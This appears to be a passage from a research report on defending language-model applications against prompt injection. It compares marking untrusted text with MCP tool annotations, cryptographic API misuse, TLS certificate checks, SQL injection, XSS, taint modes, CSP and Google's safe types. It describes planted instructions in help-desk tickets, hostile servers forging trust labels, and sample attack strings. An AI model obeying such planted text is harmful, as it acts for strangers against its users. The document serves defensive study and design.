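Tool authors who want a listing in a large company's directory have a stronger reason to annotate. Anthropic's submission requirements include a title and the applicable readOnlyHint or destructiveHint on every tool in its directory. According to Anthropic's help page, missing annotations are the most common problem with submissions and account for 30% of rejections. Working out the share of all submissions that lack annotations would also require knowing how many Anthropic rejects. Still, many of these authors missed a written requirement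 that they had a reason to meet.

OpenAI asks for more, requiring an explicit true or false for readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint on every tool in its submission form, as a developer stuck at that step reported in *MCP submission blocked*. The form can check only that a value is present, so OpenAI also reviews whether it is correct. In a rejection notice quoted by another developer in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, OpenAI objected that annotations didn't seem to match the tool's behavior and asked for a justification of each value. OpenAI's guidelines list incorrect or missing annotations as a common cause of rejection.

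Requiring hints is much closer to a secure default than making them optional, because a forgotten hint produces an error before any user sees the tool. The requirement may also be one reason hosted tools have more annotations than local ones. In Afsar's data, more than half of the 2,766 tools had no annotations, which are optional. The specification does require every tool to have a valid schema for its inputs, and none of the same tools broke the rules Afsar checked. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of requiring information, because programming libraries often generate the schema from the code, but no library can reliably tell from a function's inputs whether it deletes anything.

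### Proposals for trust labels on tool results

An annotation applies to a whole tool, but one tool can return text from many people. A search of a help desk's records might return a colleague's note and a stranger's ticket in the same result. To mark the ticket correctly, the server would need to label each item it returns. The current specification, from July 2026, has optional fields on results for intended audience, priority and time of last change, but none for who wrote the text or how far to trust it.

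Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed such labels for both trust and sensitivity in SEP-1913. A commit message reproduced in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists the labels for results, which would let a server mark data as sensitive or private, as coming from the open world, or as showing signs of malicious activity, and record its source. Labeling each item separately would handle mixed results such as those from the help-desk search.

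The proposal also includes rules for combining labels over a session. As Dumbris describes them, sensitivity can only rise, a yes-or-no label stays at yes once any item sets it, and the record of sources keeps growing. After the assistant reads one ticket from the public form, the whole session would count as exposed to outside text, and the client could require approval before any email goes out. Runtimes that enforce labels, such as Microsoft's FIDES, could use the same information. The drawback is that these rules can mark too much. A help-desk assistant reads strangers' tickets all day, so nearly every session would soon carry the most cautious label, and staff would have to approve nearly every email.

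In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 proposes a Python library that lets servers declare how sensitive their data is and where it comes from, and lets clients apply policies based on those declarations. This would move the work of labeling from the caller to the tool's author, who is often better placed to do it. For example, the ticket tool's author can see which table a row came from. But if the database never recorded which tickets came through the public form, the tool's author can't label them correctly either.

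SEP-1913 has made little visible progress since its publication in November 2025. It was still a draft when the project chartered an interest group on annotations in April 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's guidelines, a draft has a sponsor but must still pass a formal review by the core maintainers and have a working implementation before it becomes final. The group's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists whether results should carry such labels at all as an open question, and the group can only make recommendations. In late October, Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals included no proposal for such labels.

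The maintainers worry most that whoever writes a hostile server can put anything in its annotations. When they first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the original proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. They compromised by making every annotation a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers, according to the documentation for MCP's TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*.

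The project now asks whether each newly proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the project thinks it belongs in a layer that can enforce it, such as the authorization system or the runtime. A label marking results as trustworthy fails this test badly, because an attacker who runs the server would simply attach it. Marking results as untrusted works better, since nobody gains much by doing so falsely. It would also help in the ordinary case where the server is honest and only the text is hostile, as with the company's own ticket server.

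A client could therefore safely let labels from an unknown server lower its trust in a result, but never raise it. It would also have to treat unlabeled results as untrusted. Otherwise, if tool authors added labels no more often than they fill in annotations, the output of about a quarter of the hosted tools in the census and nearly three fifths of the local tools in Afsar's sample would be unprotected.

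## Developer misuse of cryptography and TLS libraries

Researchers have studied how developers use cryptography for much longer than they have studied marking or MCP annotations. They have counted mistakes in thousands of finished applications and run experiments in which developers wrote code. As with marking, an application usually works just as well without the security step. Badly encrypted data still decrypts correctly, and an app that never checks a server's identity still connects.

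### A default that half the apps used

For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play in mid-2012 and picked out those that used Java's cryptography functions. Their tool, CryptoLint, works backward through the compiled program from each call to these functions to find the values the call receives, then checks six rules, such as never using a fixed encryption key. Of the 11,748 apps it could analyze, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

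The most common mistake was to leave something out. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a program also needs a mode, which is a method for handling longer data. Java lets the developer name the mode or omit it:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES");                   // the library picks the mode: ECB
Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");  // the developer picks CBC
```

ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext. Cryptographers test for this kind of leak with a game in which an attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one, and must guess which. Against ECB, the attacker picks one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks. If the two encrypted blocks match, the attacker knows the first message was encrypted.

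In 5,656 apps (48%), the developer had named only the cipher and got ECB mode by default. Java's documentation for the function didn't mention that default. In another 2,000 apps, the developer had specified ECB explicitly.

The same library had a safe default for the starting value in CBC mode, which must be random for each message. If the developer supplied none, the library generated a random one. Even so, 1,932 apps supplied a fixed value, which a safe default can't prevent.

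A better default mode would have helped a good deal but not solved the problem. Using ECB was the only mistake in 3,033 of the apps, so if nobody had used it, the share of apps with a mistake would have fallen from 88% to 62%.

The 88% is the share of apps with at least one mistake of any kind. On average, about 26% of the apps broke each rule. Breaking a rule also doesn't always create a security hole. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) cite rates of 87% to 96% from earlier Android studies, but note that those studies didn't check whether the findings were valid or how severe they were. Of the 936 open-source Java applications they studied themselves, 88% had at least one misuse, and they rated nearly half of the misuses as highly severe. But about one in four alerts on Java's class for computing hashes (short fingerprints of data) was harmless, because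 the program wasn't using the hash for security.

Egele and colleagues also followed the history of an open-source password manager. Over two years, its developer went from ECB to CBC with a fixed starting value, and then to random starting values from a generator that isn't meant for cryptography. Every version stored and retrieved passwords correctly, so using the app would never have exposed the mistakes.

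### Certificate checks that developers broke or turned off

TLS, often called by its older name SSL, protects connections between an app and a server. The server presents a certificate, and the app has to check that a trusted authority issued it and that it names the right server. If the app skips either check, someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can pose as the server and read everything the app sends.

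Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012), in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, scanned 13,500 popular free apps and found code that might accept a wrong certificate in 8% of them. They then audited 100 selected apps by hand and successfully attacked 41. The 8% is far below the 48% of apps that used ECB by default, and the defaults probably explain much of the difference. Android checks certificates unless a developer replaces the check, whereas developers had to do something extra to avoid ECB. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 8% is a share of all the scanned apps, some of which may not use TLS.

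Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested software outside the browser, including payment libraries, cloud tools and banking apps. They diverted each program's connection to their own server, which presented certificates the program should have rejected, including a valid one for another domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. They report individual failures but no overall rate, so the study can't show how common the problem was, but it helps explain how competent developers got the check wrong.

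Amazon's payment library for PHP, for example, contained a line like this:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

The line turned off the check of the server's name, though it looks as if it turns the check on. cURL, the library that makes the connection, took a number for this setting. The default, 2, compared the name in the certificate with the server's name, while 1 only checked that the certificate contained some name. PHP converts `true` to 1. Amazon's developers would have been safe if they had deleted the line. PayPal made the same mistake while repairing an older version that had turned off all certificate checks.

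Georgiev and colleagues called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad." Stenberg (2012), cURL's lead developer, replied in a mailing-list post titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* that, as far as he could tell, they based this verdict entirely on that one option. In newer versions of cURL, setting the option to 1 has the same effect as setting it to 2, so this natural mistake is harmless.

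Documentation didn't reliably prevent mistakes either. Python's `urllib` documentation warned in a bright pink box that the library didn't check certificates. Developers still used Python's URL libraries for sensitive connections, including one from a Mozilla project to PayPal.

Other developers turned the check off on purpose. A test server often has a certificate that no authority has signed, so a correct check rejects it and the connection fails. Georgiev and colleagues quote a forum user who credited a tutorial on disabling the check with solving "my biggest problem in the project." Some developers then forgot to turn it back on before release. The Android app of Chase, a large American bank, replaced the standard check with code that checked nothing, which the researchers suspect was left over from development.

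Sometimes the application's developer had no part in the mistake. Amazon's Java library for its cloud service relied on a middleware package, which relied on an old version of a connection library that never checked whether the name on a certificate matched the server's. Its developers had fixed this years earlier, but the middleware still shipped with the old version. A framework that puts tool results in the wrong message role can pass that mistake on to applications in the same way.

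In *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues extended their work to iOS apps and developer forums to find out why certificate checks fail so often. They concluded that careless developers were only part of the cause, and proposed changes to Android that would stop an app from breaking certificate validation by accident or on purpose.

### Five libraries and the same tasks

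Counts of misuse in finished apps can't separate the effect of a library from the effect of the developers who choose it. To separate the two, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) assigned 256 Python developers from GitHub to one of five libraries, largely at random, in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. Some developers generated and stored a secret key, then encrypted text with it (symmetric tasks). Others worked with a pair of keys and checked a certificate (asymmetric tasks). The instructions described an app for citizen scientists whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, so the participants knew that security mattered.

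The table gives the odds of success on the symmetric tasks, compared with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries.

| Library | Designed to be easy to use | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 (could be chance) |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (could be chance) | 19 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (could be chance) | 11 |
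| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |

The three libraries designed for ease of use make most of the cryptographic choices themselves, so developers have fewer chances to choose badly. Cryptography.io has a simple interface that covers the symmetric tasks, but several asymmetric tasks need a lower-level interface where developers make the choices. The odds of a secure solution were 19 times as high with cryptography.io as with PyCrypto on symmetric tasks, but only about 1.5 times as high on asymmetric tasks.

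Keyczar had the best security result but nearly the worst documentation. Its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. A secure library that developers can't get to work may not improve security much, because many will switch to another one.

PyCrypto and M2Crypto both require the developer to choose a cipher, so comparing them shows the effect of copied examples. A web search for PyCrypto encryption led first to examples with DES, an outdated cipher, while the same search for M2Crypto led to examples with AES. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. No M2Crypto user chose an insecure cipher. Developers also had a good reason to paste code, since it tripled the odds that a solution worked.

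Developers may not follow a good example if the documentation doesn't explain it. Cryptography.io's documentation used a random salt, a value mixed into a password so that identical passwords give different results, but didn't explain why the salt should be random. Participants who used the library chose fixed salts more often than other participants did. With AWS's "xyz" suffix for Bedrock tags, the risk is instead that developers will copy the example, which is unsafe.

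For about 20% of the working solutions, the participant wrongly believed the code was secure. Nadi, Mezini and colleagues (2016) studied Java developers through forum posts, code repositories and a survey, and also found that the developers were surprisingly confident despite their difficulties. A survey asking developers whether they mark untrusted text would therefore probably overstate how often they do it correctly.

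The experiment has several weaknesses. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the results include only 256 of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part. Users of M2Crypto and Keyczar were about half as likely as PyCrypto users to finish, so those who did may have been unusually persistent. Each library also came with its own documentation, so the study can't fully separate the effects of a library's design from those of its instructions. Every participant also knew that the task called for encryption, which real developers often have to realize for themselves.

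### When nobody asks for security

Studies of password storage test whether developers add security on their own, since a login page works the same whether or not passwords are stored securely. A website should store a salted hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash should come from a deliberately slow function, so that a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the passwords.

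For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina and colleagues had 20 computer science students write code for storing passwords, and they repeated the study with more students in 2018. According to the group's 2019 summary, no student in either study stored the passwords securely without being explicitly asked to. Many of the students who weren't asked said afterward that they would have stored the passwords securely for a company.

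Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse with 43 freelance developers they hired online. The researchers posed as a client building a social networking site (The Register, 2019), so the freelancers thought the job was real. They explicitly asked about half of the freelancers to store passwords securely. Eighteen of the first submissions stored passwords in plain text, and 15 of those came from freelancers who hadn't been asked for secure storage. The researchers then asked those 18 freelancers to add security.

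The request strongly affected whether developers protected the passwords at all, but had less effect on how well they did it. Only 15 of the 43 used a salt, and 16 had obviously copied code from the internet, according to Sophos News (2019). Some freelancers who tried to store passwords securely used methods that experts had long abandoned. A request makes security a priority, but the remaining mistakes come from a lack of knowledge.

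The samples were small, and the freelancers had a single small job for a stranger, so employees who maintain a product for years may behave differently. But a help-desk manager who orders an AI assistant is much like the researchers' invented client. The manager will ask for an assistant that can answer tickets and is unlikely to ask the developer to mark the tickets as untrusted. Even a general request for security may not be enough, because the developer has to know that marking exists, whereas password hashing had been standard advice for decades by the time of these studies.

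### Warnings inside the library

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tried to supply the feedback that insecure code normally doesn't give. They modified PyCrypto to print a red warning whenever a program created a weak cipher or hash. The warning gave the file and line number, explained the risk, supplied secure code to paste in, and explained how to turn the warning off.

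The researchers had 53 Python developers attempt two of Acar and colleagues' symmetric cryptography tasks with either the modified library or the ordinary one. Of those who saw a warning, 73% fixed their code. Participants who wrote code that triggered a warning were 15 times as likely to make it secure as participants who wrote similar code with the ordinary library. Nobody had to install a new tool or learn a new interface, and the warnings had no significant effect on how usable participants found the library.

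This is a large effect for such a small change, but the sample was small. Of the 177 people who began the tasks, only 70 finished them, and five left after triggering a warning in the modified library. The library also warned about only some mistakes. It detected weak ciphers and ECB mode, for example, but not keys stored without encryption. Developers who saw no warning could have assumed their code was fine.

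### Why a missing mark is harder to spot

Several causes of cryptography misuse apply directly to marking. An application with unmarked tickets passes its functional tests, some platforms treat unmarked text as safe, developers copy prompt templates from the web, and clients rarely ask for marking. But the rates don't carry over. The 88% in Egele and colleagues' study depends on which six mistakes they looked for and how many chances each app had to make them, so it can't serve as an estimate of the share of untrusted text that callers leave unmarked.

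Misuse is harder to detect in a library that builds prompts than in a cryptography library. Gorski and colleagues didn't have to worry about false alarms when designing their warning, because the ciphers on their list are weak no matter who uses them or why. A library that builds prompts has no such list. The sentence "Send last month's invoice to this address" is legitimate when a staff member types it and an attack when a stranger plants it in a ticket, yet the string and the call that sends it to the model can be identical in both cases. A library that warned about every unmarked string would also warn about the developer's own instructions.

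The contrast isn't absolute, because some cryptographic mistakes also depend on where a value came from. To find fixed encryption keys, CryptoLint traces each key back through the program and raises an alert if every value behind it is a constant. A checker for prompts could do the same trace and draw the opposite conclusion. A constant is dangerous as a key because anyone who has the app can extract it, but it is a good sign in an instruction because only the developer could have written it. A tool could therefore check fairly easily that a system prompt contains nothing except constants. (Some safe types for web code enforce a similar rule.)

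Such a tool would flag the code if the developer pasted a ticket into the system prompt. It couldn't determine which of the other strings need marking, because the trace often ends at a database query. The code shows that the text came from a table of tickets, but it may not show who can write to that table. CryptoLint had a milder version of this limit. When a starting value for CBC wasn't a constant, the tool couldn't determine whether it was random or predictable.

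A few marking mistakes are visible without tracing. If a request lacks the tags for Bedrock's prompt-attack filter, Bedrock could return a warning that shows the line of code to change, like Gorski and colleagues' warning. This would reach developers who don't know about the tags, but not a developer who tags the staff member's question and forgets the tickets, because that request looks correct.

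Marking may also be harder to learn than a safe cipher call. A developer who has found the right line for encrypting data can reuse it throughout the application, but marking requires a new judgment for every source. A developer who has decided correctly about tickets must still decide what to do with attachments or calendar invitations. Acar and colleagues mention a similar finding from an earlier comparison of web frameworks, in which automatic protection improved security, while developers easily forgot protection they had to apply by hand.

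Developers turned off certificate checks because correct checks interrupted their work, and an agent platform that blocks unmarked input would interrupt them too. The quickest way to get a blocked test running would be to mark all the input as trusted, and that line of code could easily remain in the released product, as the disabled checks did. For TLS, Georgiev and colleagues recommend giving the test program a separate, temporary list of trusted certificates, which leaves the check in place. An agent platform could similarly offer a test mode with invented data and tools that can't send anything.

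They also suggest that libraries describe options by their consequences. For example, they would replace "verify hostname" with "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?" Current chat APIs don't describe consequences this way. A developer who puts a retrieved email in the "user" role can't tell from the name that the model will treat the email as the user's own words. Developers would be less likely to misunderstand a field called "text that a stranger may have written", though the name is clumsy.

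### What coding models do without a request

AI models now write much of the code that calls these libraries. Developers wouldn't need to know about the safe call if a model always chose it, but a model that copied the common unsafe call could spread that mistake much further than a bad Stack Overflow answer.

In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions that included vulnerable code but were about something else. The models warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In one example, a developer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the certificate check. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

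Both the result and the remedy resemble those for human developers. In a trial with 50 of the questions, adding a short request such as "Address security vulnerabilities" made warnings somewhat more common, but the people who most need a warning are the least likely to add such a request. Giving the model the results of a CodeQL scan also helped.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, had seven AI tools write Python code from 81 descriptions. All seven produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of types the researchers rated critical or high in severity. The descriptions were designed to lead to particular flaws, so the results don't show how often everyday requests produce insecure code. The researchers also used GPT-4o, one of the seven tools, to detect six of the twelve kinds of flaw.

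In one of their examples, a model chose a safe library call without being asked to. The task was to read an image's name from a web address and return that image. Gemini's code opened any file the visitor named, even one listing system accounts. IBM's watsonx used a function that refuses any path outside the image folder. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the task description said that the program calls `open()`, the unsafe route, and a model that follows a flawed description closely will reproduce its flaws.

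The descriptions of the password tasks in this collection already ask for hashing, so the tasks can't show whether an unprompted model would do better than the students who stored passwords insecurely when nobody mentioned security.

Both studies used models that are several generations old, including Claude 3 and GPT-4 or GPT-4o, even though one appeared in 2026. Newer models write much better code in general, so these results can't show how much of the security problem remains. Neither study tests whether a coding model marks untrusted text when it builds an application around another model. Prompt injection isn't among the twelve weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues covered.

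Researchers could base a fair test on the design of the password studies. They would ask a coding model to add an assistant to an existing help desk, mention security in only half of the requests, and check where the tickets end up in the prompt. They would also need to vary how much of the project the model can access. With access to all of it, the model could read the public contact form, the database schema and the prompt template together, and work out that strangers can write tickets. That would be an advantage over a warning inside a library, which can draw on only the final call. Claude Opus did similar tracing when it checked CodeQL's 86 alerts from Python projects. But if the contact form is in another team's repository, the model may have access only to a database column called "body". The developer would then have to tell it who can write to that column, or it would have to treat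 the text as untrusted.

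## SQL injection and cross-site scripting, from escaping by hand to safe types

Web developers had to keep data from being read as instructions long before language models. A website builds database commands and web pages out of text, and some of that text comes from strangers. For years, each developer had to neutralize such text by hand wherever it entered a command or a page. Some companies have since moved most of that work into libraries, compilers and browsers, and a few have published how their bug counts changed.

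### One query, built two ways

Suppose the help desk's website lets staff look up tickets by customer name. The site sends the database a command in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the developer builds the command by joining strings:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

In SQL injection, someone enters text that the database reads as part of a command. If someone enters the name `Ana`, the database returns Ana's tickets. If they enter `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every customer's tickets.

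Developers traditionally guarded against SQL injection by escaping values, which here means doubling each quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. They have to do this for every value in every query. Escaping also fails when the query has no quotation marks around the value, as with a ticket number, because `5 OR 1=1` contains nothing to escape.

A parameterized query sends the command and the value separately:

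```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The usual form of this is a prepared statement. The database parses the command first, treating the question mark as a placeholder for one value. The command's structure is already fixed when the name arrives, so no name can change it, and the database searches for a customer whose name is the attacker's text.

The database system MySQL introduced prepared statements in 2004. Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI still had to ask software companies to use them, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). Dark Reading's *CISA Seeks to Curtail 'Unforgivable' SQL Injection Defects* (2024) reports that the agencies issued the alert after criminals exploited a SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit. The attacks affected 2,769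 organizations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security firm Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

SQL injection also ranked third on the 2023 CWE Top 25, a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. This suggests the mistake was still not rare after two decades in which a complete and free remedy was available, though the ranking doesn't measure what share of queries is vulnerable or how often developers still build queries by joining strings.

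One reason is that the old route still works. The `execute` function in both examples takes a string, and it can't tell whether the developer wrote that string or assembled it from a visitor's input. Both versions run, and both return Ana's tickets. Placeholders also stand only for values. A developer who wants to let staff choose which column to sort by can't use one for the column's name, and will often go back to joining strings. (The safe way is to check the choice against a fixed list.)

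Building a SQL query by joining strings sometimes fails on harmless input. The apostrophe in a customer's name, such as O'Brien, breaks the first query with a syntax error, which may alert the developer to the problem. Pasting an unmarked support ticket into a prompt never causes such an error.

CISA and the FBI blame these flaws on developers' inattention, but they address most of their advice to manufacturers, telling them to make the secure option the default in their development libraries. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Google's Christoph Kern blames the design of functions that accept any string as a command. Developers who call such a function have to ensure that every string they pass is safe, and in a large program someone will eventually get one wrong.

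### Escaping for a web page

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the equivalent attack on web pages. If a customer posts a product review containing a small program, and the shop's site inserts the review into the page unchanged, the program runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. The program can do what those readers can do on the site, such as view their account details. Kern (2014), in *Preventing script injection vulnerabilities through software design*, called such flaws simple in cause and remedy but surprisingly hard to prevent in large applications.

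Escaping is harder in web pages than in SQL because a page mixes several languages. A user's review may end up between two HTML tags, inside a tag's attribute, in a web address, or in JavaScript, and different characters are dangerous in each place. Developers therefore use several sanitizers, functions that each make text safe for one kind of place, and must choose the right one every time.

*ScriptGard* (Saxena, Molnar and Livshits, 2011) measured how often developers chose the right sanitizers in one large, routinely audited application with more than 400,000 lines of code. The paper's tool modified the running server to record every operation on text, including which sanitizers the program applied. It then parsed the finished pages as a browser would, to find where each piece of text ended up and which sanitizers it needed there.

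Across 53 pages, the tool followed 25,209 paths on which the program sanitized text. On 1,558 of them (about 6%), the program used the wrong sanitizers for the place where the text would appear. On 1,207 of those, the tool couldn't rule out that the text came from an untrusted source. On the other 351, the text was trusted anyway.

Some of the errors were very hard to see. On 273 paths, the developers had used two correct sanitizers in the wrong order. When text goes into an HTML attribute that is inside a JavaScript string, the browser decodes the JavaScript first and the HTML second, so the program must encode for HTML first and for JavaScript second. In the opposite order, the JavaScript encoder turns a quotation mark into `\u0022`, and the HTML encoder finds nothing to change. The browser then turns `\u0022` back into a quotation mark, which closes the attribute and lets an attacker add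 a script.

Sanitizing by hand had a 94% success rate, but each of the 53 pages still had at least nine wrongly sanitized paths that might have carried untrusted text. The pages probably share code, so these hundreds of paths aren't all separate mistakes.

The 6% leaves out text that nobody sanitized, because the tool counted only paths with a sanitizer. Saxena and colleagues examined a small fraction of the cases more closely and couldn't turn any into an attack, partly because their tool flagged everything it couldn't prove safe, so the 6% isn't a rate of exploitable holes either. But it covers individual decisions rather than applications with at least one mistake, which makes it much closer in kind to *m*, the share of untrusted inputs that callers mark correctly, than the 88% of Android apps with a cryptographic misuse.

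Frameworks can escape text automatically, but simple automatic escaping doesn't account for where the text will appear in the output either. *DjangoChecker* (2020) presents a tool that checks applications built with Django, a popular Python framework, for sanitizers that are wrong for where the text appears. The tool found previously unknown flaws in seven of eight mature applications.

### Taint modes in Perl and Ruby

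A programming language can do the marking itself, and Perl has offered this since the early 1990s. When a developer starts a program with the `-T` option, Perl marks everything from outside the program as tainted, including command-line arguments, environment variables and the contents of files. If tainted data reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a system command, Perl stops the program. Ruby later adopted a similar scheme with several safety levels.

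Taint modes saw little use, though good counts are lacking. Their design suggests several reasons. Perl and Ruby both left the checks off by default, although Perl turns them on automatically for certain programs that run with another user's privileges. At its default level, Ruby kept the labels but blocked nothing. Developers who turned the checks on saw working programs stop, often inside a library whose author had never tested it that way.

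The labels also covered the wrong dangers for web developers, because Perl's checks mainly protect the operating system. They don't stop a program from printing tainted text into a web page, and Perl's standard database interface checks queries for taint only if the developer turns on another option. A taint label holds one bit, so it can't record that a string is safe in HTML but not in JavaScript.

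Labels were also too easy to remove. In Perl, the developer matches the value against a pattern and keeps the matching part, which Perl then treats as clean. A pattern might accept only digits, but one that accepts everything removes the label just as well. Developers in a hurry could use such a pattern to silence the error, much as others turned off certificate checks.

Ruby's maintainers disabled tainting in version 2.7 (2019) and removed its methods in version 3.2 (2022). Hardly anyone relied on it, and much of the software people ran had never supported it. The maintainers still had to keep the labels correct throughout the language and its libraries, and the feature could mislead people because it looked like protection but usually blocked nothing.

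Slowness is another obstacle to detailed tracking. With ScriptGard's full tracking and page analysis, one page that normally took 0.53 seconds took 92.73 seconds. Saxena and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown by doing the analysis before release and correcting only known bad paths afterward.

ScriptGard improved on the taint modes in one respect, by labeling trusted text instead of untrusted text. It marked the constant strings developers had written into the program and treated everything else as untrusted. If its designers overlooked a source, such as an event log that strangers could write to, text from that source still counted as untrusted, whereas the taint modes in Perl and Ruby treated text from an overlooked source as clean.

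### A browser policy that most sites weakened

Content Security Policy (CSP) gives websites a second defense if escaping fails. The site sends the browser a header that lists which scripts may run on a page, and the browser blocks the others. Each site's operator writes the policy, so the caller is still responsible.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) searched a Google index of about 100 billion pages for Content Security Policies and found 26,011 distinct ones on nearly 1.7 million hosts. Attackers could bypass 94.68% of the 22,425 policies that tried to restrict scripts, and 99.34% of all hosts with a policy got no protection against cross-site scripting.

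The most common cause was a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which allows scripts written directly into the page. Injected scripts usually take this form, so the setting removes most of the protection. Many sites had such scripts of their own, and their operators would have had to rewrite a lot of code to turn the setting off.

The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of the 2,437 policies without `unsafe-inline` or a similarly broad permission, mostly because the policy allowed a host that served something an attacker could reuse. Some hosts return a script that begins with whatever function name the request specifies. Of the 15 hosts that policies most often allowed, 14 had a weakness of this kind, although two of these were exploitable only in combination with another common setting. Site operators can hardly be expected to know which of other companies' servers have such weaknesses. Even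 Google's team for a Maps feature, which tried to keep its list strict, ended 2015 with 15 long entries, at least one of them unsafe.

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed using nonces instead. For each page, the server generates a random token, the nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script the developer intended to include. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce, which an attacker can't guess. Bedrock's tags use a similar random suffix, but to mark what should be checked rather than what should be trusted. If a developer forgets to add a nonce to a script, a feature of the site breaks, so the developer soon learns of the mistake.

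In later measurements, nonces are more common, but sites still use the unsafe setting. The table adds figures from Web Almanac's *Security*, a 2025 survey of the web, and from Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, a June 2026 crawl of the million most popular sites, run by a company that sells CSP monitoring.

| Measurement | What it counts | `unsafe-inline` | Nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016 | Distinct policies with a script rule | 87% | 1% |
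| Web Almanac, 2025 | Policies with a script rule | 92% | about 20% |
| Report URI, 2026 | All policies, including those without a script rule | 46.8% | 24.7% |

The drop to 46.8% is probably not a real improvement, because Report URI also counts the many sites that now use CSP only for other purposes, such as upgrading insecure connections. The Almanac's 92% overstates the danger, because browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies that also have a nonce. Even if they ignored it in every policy with a nonce, about 72% of the Almanac's policies with a script rule would still have the setting and no nonce.

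Such policies don't seem to improve with time alone. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used archived pages from 10,000 highly ranked domains to study how policies changed. They describe how site operators struggled for a long time to restrict content. They also found that an attacker could bypass some seemingly secure lists through domains that had expired or that the operator had misspelled.

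Web protections were adopted much more widely when infrastructure companies could turn them on for their customers. According to Report URI, the number of sites that send a header for error reporting rose from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021, and about 97% of those use Cloudflare's reporting address because Cloudflare turned the feature on by default. The number of sites with an Extended Validation certificate, which someone has to choose, buy and renew, fell by 51%. Report URI has a commercial interest in concluding that policies need monitoring, but the Cloudflare figures are hard to explain by anything other than the default setting.

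Cloudflare could make that change because it didn't need to know anything about each site. It can't turn on a strict script policy as easily, because it doesn't know which scripts the developer meant to include. To mark untrusted text in prompts, a platform likewise needs either information about the application or a rule that works without it.

### Types that only a few functions can produce

Google addressed this with a rule that works without knowing where text came from. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), Wang, Bangert and Kern describe how the company applied the rule to browser JavaScript to prevent DOM-based XSS, which is XSS that arises in that code. The DOM is the interface through which scripts change a page.

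The first part is a set of six safe types that Google defined. A type tells the compiler, the program that checks and translates code, what kind of value a variable holds. The safe types include `SafeHtml`, for HTML that a browser can safely display, and `SafeUrl`, for addresses it can safely follow. Each wraps a string, and ordinary code can't create the wrapper directly.

Only certain functions, called builders, can produce these values. One accepts only text that a developer wrote in the source code, which an attacker can't influence. Another takes any string and removes anything that could run as code. A third fills in a template and escapes each inserted value for the place where it appears, so developers don't have to choose a sanitizer. Developers can't turn this escaping off.

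Google also wrote a safe version of each sink that accepts only the matching safe type, and extended the compiler to reject any use of the original:

```ts
document.write(review);                                 // does not compile
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(review)); // compiles
```

The compiler rejects the first line even if the text in `review` is harmless, because no string, including one from a database, may enter the page without going through a builder. The compiler doesn't have to trace where `review` came from, so the check is simple and fast enough to run on every build.

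Some legitimate code can't be written this way. Google has a builder for such code that accepts anything, but the compiler rejects code that uses it unless a security expert has reviewed the code and added the file to a central list of exemptions. When Google introduced the rules, it put existing violations on the list automatically, so old code still compiled while new code had to comply. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption.

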